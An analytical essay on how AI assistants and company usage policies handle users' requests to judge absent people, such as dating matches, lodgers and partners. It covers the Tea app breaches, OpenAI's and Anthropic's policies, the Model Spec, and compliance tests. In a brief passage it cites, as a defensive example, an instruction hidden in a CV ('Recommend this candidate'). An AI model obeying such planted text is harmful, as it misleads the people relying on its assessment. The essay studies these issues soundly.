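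The user can protect herself before anyone knows whether he is a scammer. She can upload his profile picture to a reverse image search to see where else it appears online. If the search takes 50 cents' worth of her time and would prevent a $2,000 loss in one scam out of five, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a scam exceeds about 0.12%. She can do it with everyone she meets online. A search that finds nothing proves little, because a scammer can use an AI-generated face. The FTC's advice not to send money to anyone you haven't met in person works even then. Following it will occasionally disappoint an honest person who needs help, but he can ask someone who knows him.

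If she finds the picture under another name, she should be careful about whom she accuses, because the man in the photograph may be another victim whose pictures the scammer stole. Posting his face online with the word "scammer" would then harm someone who has never written to her.

### Tea and the move from warning to accusation

Tea, an American app launched in 2023, let women share such warnings about men they were dating. Women could post men's names and photographs with anonymous reviews, according to CPO Magazine's *Numerous Lawsuits After Tea App Data Breach Exposes Users’ Private Messages*. The app also offered background checks and reverse image searches. In July 2025 it reached the top of Apple's US App Store.

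A woman may not know that the man who wouldn't let her leave his flat has done the same to two others. Pooling their reports could warn the next woman he contacts, who could not learn as much from his charming messages. If such a report is five times as common about dangerous men as about harmless ones, three independent reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 125, which would raise the probability that he is dangerous from 5% to 87%.

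But anonymous reports may not be independent. One person could write all three, or a woman who reads the first might reinterpret an awkward evening as a frightening one. The man could have helped detect these problems, but Resolver's *Spilling the Tea* notes complaints that men couldn't see or answer what women posted about them. Resolver attributes much of the criticism of Tea to misogyny, though this complaint would be fair whoever made it.

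Tea soon exposed its users to danger. According to Fortune (2025), a breach leaked about 72,000 images, including 13,000 selfies and photo IDs that women had submitted to verify their accounts. A second breach exposed more than a million private messages, according to 404 Media. Fortune's *Tea, the dating app designed to be safe for women, shuts down* (2025) reports that the company took part of the app offline. People shared the leaked material on the forum 4chan. The Deep Dive's *Women's Dating Safety App Faces Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breaches* describes a lawsuit alleging that this led to harassment and to websites where strangers rated the women's looks. Ijaz counted ten class actions against the company in *Tea App Slammed With Ten Lawsuits After Data Breach*.

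Men who appeared on the app were also looking for lawyers. Aaron Minc, a defamation lawyer, told reporters that his firm had received hundreds of calls. A 1996 law generally protects apps from liability for what their users post, but the users can be sued for false and defamatory statements. In an earlier case, the woman who started an anonymous list of men in the media accused of sexual misconduct paid a six-figure settlement to one of them (Michigan Public, 2025). But in May 2025 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a privacy lawsuit by a man whom women had criticized in a Facebook group called "Are We Dating the Same Guy".

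Anonymity is the hardest issue. An employee of a company that removes posts about men told 404 Media that Tea's anonymity caused "a cesspool of defamation" and that it would be better if women showed their faces. Showing their faces would discourage false posts, but it would also discourage a woman from posting about an ex-boyfriend who might come after her. The breach showed why she would worry, yet Slashdot's *Despite Breach and Lawsuits, Tea Dating App Surges in Popularity* describes people filling the comments under Tea's next Instagram post with requests to join.

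Making a warning public changes the harms weighed in the threshold formula. If the woman with the dating match chooses to meet in a café, a harmless man loses almost nothing. If she names him on an app with up to four million users, he may lose friends or a job, and he can't see the post to correct it. Suppose this harm counts as 50, and a public warning about a dangerous man would prevent harm to other women that counts as 100. The threshold is then 50/150, or 33%. His preference for meeting at his flat suggests a 14% chance that he is dangerous, which easily justifies choosing the café but not posting the warning.

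A woman who has been attacked by a man knows what he did and doesn't have to infer it. She may have good reason to warn others, and an assistant can help her do it. It can suggest telling a friend who is about to meet him, or reporting him to the police or the dating app, who can investigate. If she still wants to post about him, it can help her write what he did and when, such as "On May 3 he stood in front of the door and wouldn't let me leave", without calling him a "predator" or "psychopath". It should also tell her that he might sue and that an anonymous account may not stay anonymous.

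## What AI companies' rules allow

A woman who asks an assistant about a man from a dating app usually has no duties to him under EU data protection law, but she has agreed to the AI company's usage policy. OpenAI's policy, read literally, forbids her question. Anthropic's policy probably allows the question, but it also allows some answers that would be unfair to him.

### OpenAI's ban on evaluating people

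OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior". The clause also covers evaluations based on personal traits or biometric data, and lists social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes as examples. It makes no exception for private use.

The woman, the manager and the homeowner are all asking for this kind of evaluation, as are a best man who wants help with a toast about the groom's loyalty and a teacher writing a reference for a former student. Another clause forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. That ban would apply to an employee who asks whether her boss's email sounds annoyed.

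The literal reading is worst for the girlfriend whose boyfriend strangled her. OpenAI also forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". The word "solely" leaves room for a prediction based on past violence, but the clause on social behavior has no such qualifier, so read literally it covers the strangling. OpenAI can hardly want ChatGPT to withhold a warning from her. OpenAI (2025) promised ChatGPT's users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared that version with the latest one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and reports that this group of principles hasn't changed.

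There are other signs that OpenAI means something narrower. The clause comes under a general ban on attempts to compromise people's privacy. OpenAI also cites it in its rules on political campaigning, which forbid campaigns from using its tools to work out which voter should get which message. In October 2025 the company added a section to the Model Spec with examples of relationship advice, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Such advice is hard to give without evaluating how somebody behaved. OpenAI is probably targeting organizations that sort people, and probably wouldn't close the account of a woman who asks about a date.

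Still, a rule that nearly everybody breaks is a poor guide to what is wrong. A letting agency that rates 500 would-be tenants can't tell from the clause that its conduct is worse than the best man's. OpenAI could fix this by adding a sentence saying that the clause doesn't cover ordinary advice about people the user knows. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change to the clause.

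### How closely the wording follows the AI Act

The clause in OpenAI's usage policies looks like a shortened version of the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring. It leaves out the ban's conditions, which OpenAI includes in a summary on its help page for European customers. One condition is that the score must lead to bad treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated setting. Anthropic's policy follows the Act in some places and departs from it in others.

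| | EU's AI Act | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging people by social behavior | Bans scores that lead to certain kinds of bad treatment | Bans any evaluation | Bans scores and ratings without notice or consent |
| Inferring emotions | Bans it at work and in education, from biometric data | Bans it in the same places, from any data | Bans systems and techniques for it anywhere |
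| Inferring sexual orientation | Bans it from biometric data | Bans it from any data | Bans it from biometric data |
| Medical or safety exception for emotions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purely personal use | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

OpenAI's broader wording is sometimes an improvement. It forbids using the interview transcript, as well as the video, to infer that the applicant was nervous, while the Act doesn't cover the transcript. It also forbids using a colleague's work messages to infer whether he is gay. Anthropic's clause on sexual orientation covers only biometric data such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't cover the messages. A user who asks for that inference might still break Anthropic's general rule against violating privacy law, depending on where she lives and whether the law applies to her.

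### Ratings, labels and consent

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It forbids scoring or rating people for trustworthiness or social behavior "without notification or their consent". The rule covers a single rating based on four emails, which the Act's ban usually wouldn't cover. The homeowner who asks Claude to rate the lodger out of 10 without telling him breaks the rule.

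The homeowner could apparently comply by telling the lodger, because on the most natural reading either notice or consent is enough. Notice would help the lodger somewhat, since he could offer a reference before the homeowner relied on the rating. Consent may help less. Predictim's babysitters consented, but they would have lost the job if they had refused. The Act's ban on social scoring has no exception for consent, so in the EU a rating could satisfy this clause and still be illegal. It would then break Anthropic's separate rule against violating the law.

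Anthropic doesn't define "rating", so it is also unclear whether a label counts as one. The European Commission treats "unreliable" as a score under the Act. If only numbers and grades count, Claude can't call the lodger a 3 out of 10 but can call him "probably dishonest", which is at least as damaging and no better supported. It could also tell the girlfriend that her boyfriend is a narcissist.

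Another clause forbids monitoring a person's communications without consent, including by analyzing data already collected. It would plausibly apply to a man who copies two years of messages from his partner's phone and asks Claude to look for signs of an affair. Messages she sent him are different, because she meant him to read them, but the policy doesn't distinguish between the two. Its exclusions cover content moderation, journalism, anonymized analysis and monitoring that people have agreed to, for example to detect fraud on a bank account. None of them mentions advice about a friend or partner. The exclusion for agreed monitoring doesn't cover a woman who wants to know whether her online admirer is a scammer, because he hasn't consented.

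### When the lodger must learn that AI was involved

Anthropic has stricter requirements for what it calls high-risk recommendations. These recommendations include approving, denying or ranking rental applications, and screening, ranking or rejecting job candidates. A qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation before anyone acts on it and must have the authority to change it. Reviewers count as qualified if their training or experience equips them to judge Claude's output. The person the recommendation concerns must also be told clearly that AI was used.

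In 2025 Anthropic said these requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, as Neowin reported, so a firm that used Claude internally to choose staff might have escaped them. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation, but Anthropic excludes related work that stops short of one. For the homeowner, the line runs roughly as follows:

| The homeowner asks Claude to | Do the requirements apply? |
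|---|---|
| Explain how much notice lodgers generally get | No, this is general information |
| Summarize the lodger's emails | No, this is internal analysis |
| Write a refusal after deciding to turn him down | No, a person has already decided |
| Rank him against two other applicants | Yes |
| Say whether to accept him | Yes |
| Say whether he is trustworthy | Unclear |

Even advice to accept a lodger needs a review. Anthropic lets users skip the review for some wholly favorable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for decisions about housing or jobs. This makes sense, because accepting one lodger usually means refusing another.

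The most important case is the unclear one, where Claude gives the homeowner its opinion of the lodger's character. This could count as internal analysis, since the homeowner still makes the decision. But if the homeowner would never accept a lodger whom Claude had called untrustworthy, Claude's opinion decides the matter. The EU's highest court rejected a similar defense from SCHUFA where banks relied heavily on its scores. Anthropic could adopt the court's test by applying its own requirements to any assessment that the user relies on heavily.

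The review adds little when a user acts alone. The homeowner asks the question, reads the answer and makes the decision, so a human is already involved, but no second person checks the homeowner's judgment. A homeowner letting a room for the first time may not be qualified. A reviewer could help in a firm, but people in one hiring experiment followed strongly biased AI recommendations up to 90% of the time.

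The duty to disclose could make more difference. If the homeowner writes, "I used an AI to help me choose", the lodger learns something that a private individual may not have to tell him under data protection law. He can then ask what the homeowner pasted in, and he can explain why the video call was postponed. But Anthropic doesn't require the homeowner to show him the AI's answer, and he is unlikely to find out if the homeowner ignores the rule.

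OpenAI requires less. Its policy forbids automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment and credit "without human review", but it doesn't require the reviewer to be qualified or anyone to tell the applicant that AI was used. A manager who reads ChatGPT's advice and then rejects an applicant has probably complied with that clause, although the clause on evaluating people, if read literally, forbids asking for the advice.

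None of this applies to the woman with the dating match, because neither company lists dating as a high-stakes area. Both policies allow the assistant to suggest meeting at a café and calling a friend, since neither suggestion requires evaluating the man.

### How OpenAI wants its models to answer

A usage policy sets rules for a model's users, but it doesn't determine what the model will say. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes how the company wants the model to behave, while the usage policies set out what the company expects of users. So the homeowner can break the policy by asking a question that ChatGPT will answer.

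The Spec gives fixed rules the most authority, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then from developers who build products on its models, and then from users. In the 2025 version, quoted text has no authority. This is sensible, because otherwise the model might obey an applicant who hid "Recommend this candidate" in her CV. It also means the model doesn't have to obey the lodger if one of his emails says "Please keep my divorce between us". His request is only evidence of what he wants, though his interests still count under the rules about harm and honesty.

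Several of those rules do help him. The 2025 version lists inaccurate and damaging information about a person as an example of a model's mistakes, and says that expressing uncertainty can reduce the impact. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification should matter when a user writes, "My boyfriend is a narcissist, so how do I handle him?" The new section suggests that if a model is asked whether the applicant lied, it should admit that it can't reliably tell.

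The latest version dates from October 29, 2026 and organizes the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The lodger is certainly affected, so this is a reason for the model to consider how a wrong answer would harm him. Mowshowitz reports that the fixed rules now put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. He considers that a bad change, but it could protect a colleague whose illness the model might otherwise reveal. It is less clear whether a guess about the colleague's health "exposes" anything, particularly if the guess is wrong.

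The new version also asks the model to consider what users might think after reflection. In an example Mowshowitz quotes, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. For the girlfriend with the ten cold messages, the model would point out that there are other explanations and that she hasn't asked him, then leave the choice to her.

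Users can also override some protections, including the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, with an explicit instruction. If a user in a dispute writes "Just take my side tonight", the model may do so. That is harmless if she wants comfort, but less so if she sends the answer to the other person as an impartial verdict.

Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new examples because many have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This is a real weakness in the lodger's case, where the values conflict, since faithfulness to the homeowner favors a frank opinion but care for the lodger favors restraint. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude's constitution, as emphasizing character and virtue more than rules. That approach may work better in unfamiliar cases, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell when the model has got one wrong.

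### Testing whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often the models comply, using 596 short test conversations that they wrote to cover 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Scoring its own answers may have raised GPT-5 Thinking's result.

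These figures are almost no evidence of how the models treat absent people. The test has 596 conversations for 225 points, or fewer than three per point on average. A model could fail all three conversations about judging somebody from their messages and lose only half a percentage point overall. Guo and Wolfe themselves call the test a "low-resolution view" and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test also predates the latest Spec and GPT-6.

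In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem, whether an assistant in a group chat reveals private information to the wrong people. They found that existing defenses protect privacy only partially and make the assistant less useful. Even full privacy protection would not stop an assistant from calling someone a liar.

Yuan and colleagues' test of ambiguous situations and Klem and Peters' test of quarrels told from both sides, both described earlier, come closer because they used the kind of question that users really ask. Neither study checked the answers against a company's rules.

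A company could build on them with two sets of requests. In the first, the evidence would support no verdict, as with the lodger's emails. In the second, the user would describe something that calls for a clear warning, such as strangulation or an online admirer who wants to invest the user's money. The company would need to publish the results for each set separately. With 100 requests in each set, a model that never judged anyone would get a perfect score on the first and could fail every request in the second. Its average would then be 50%, the same as for a model that condemned everybody.
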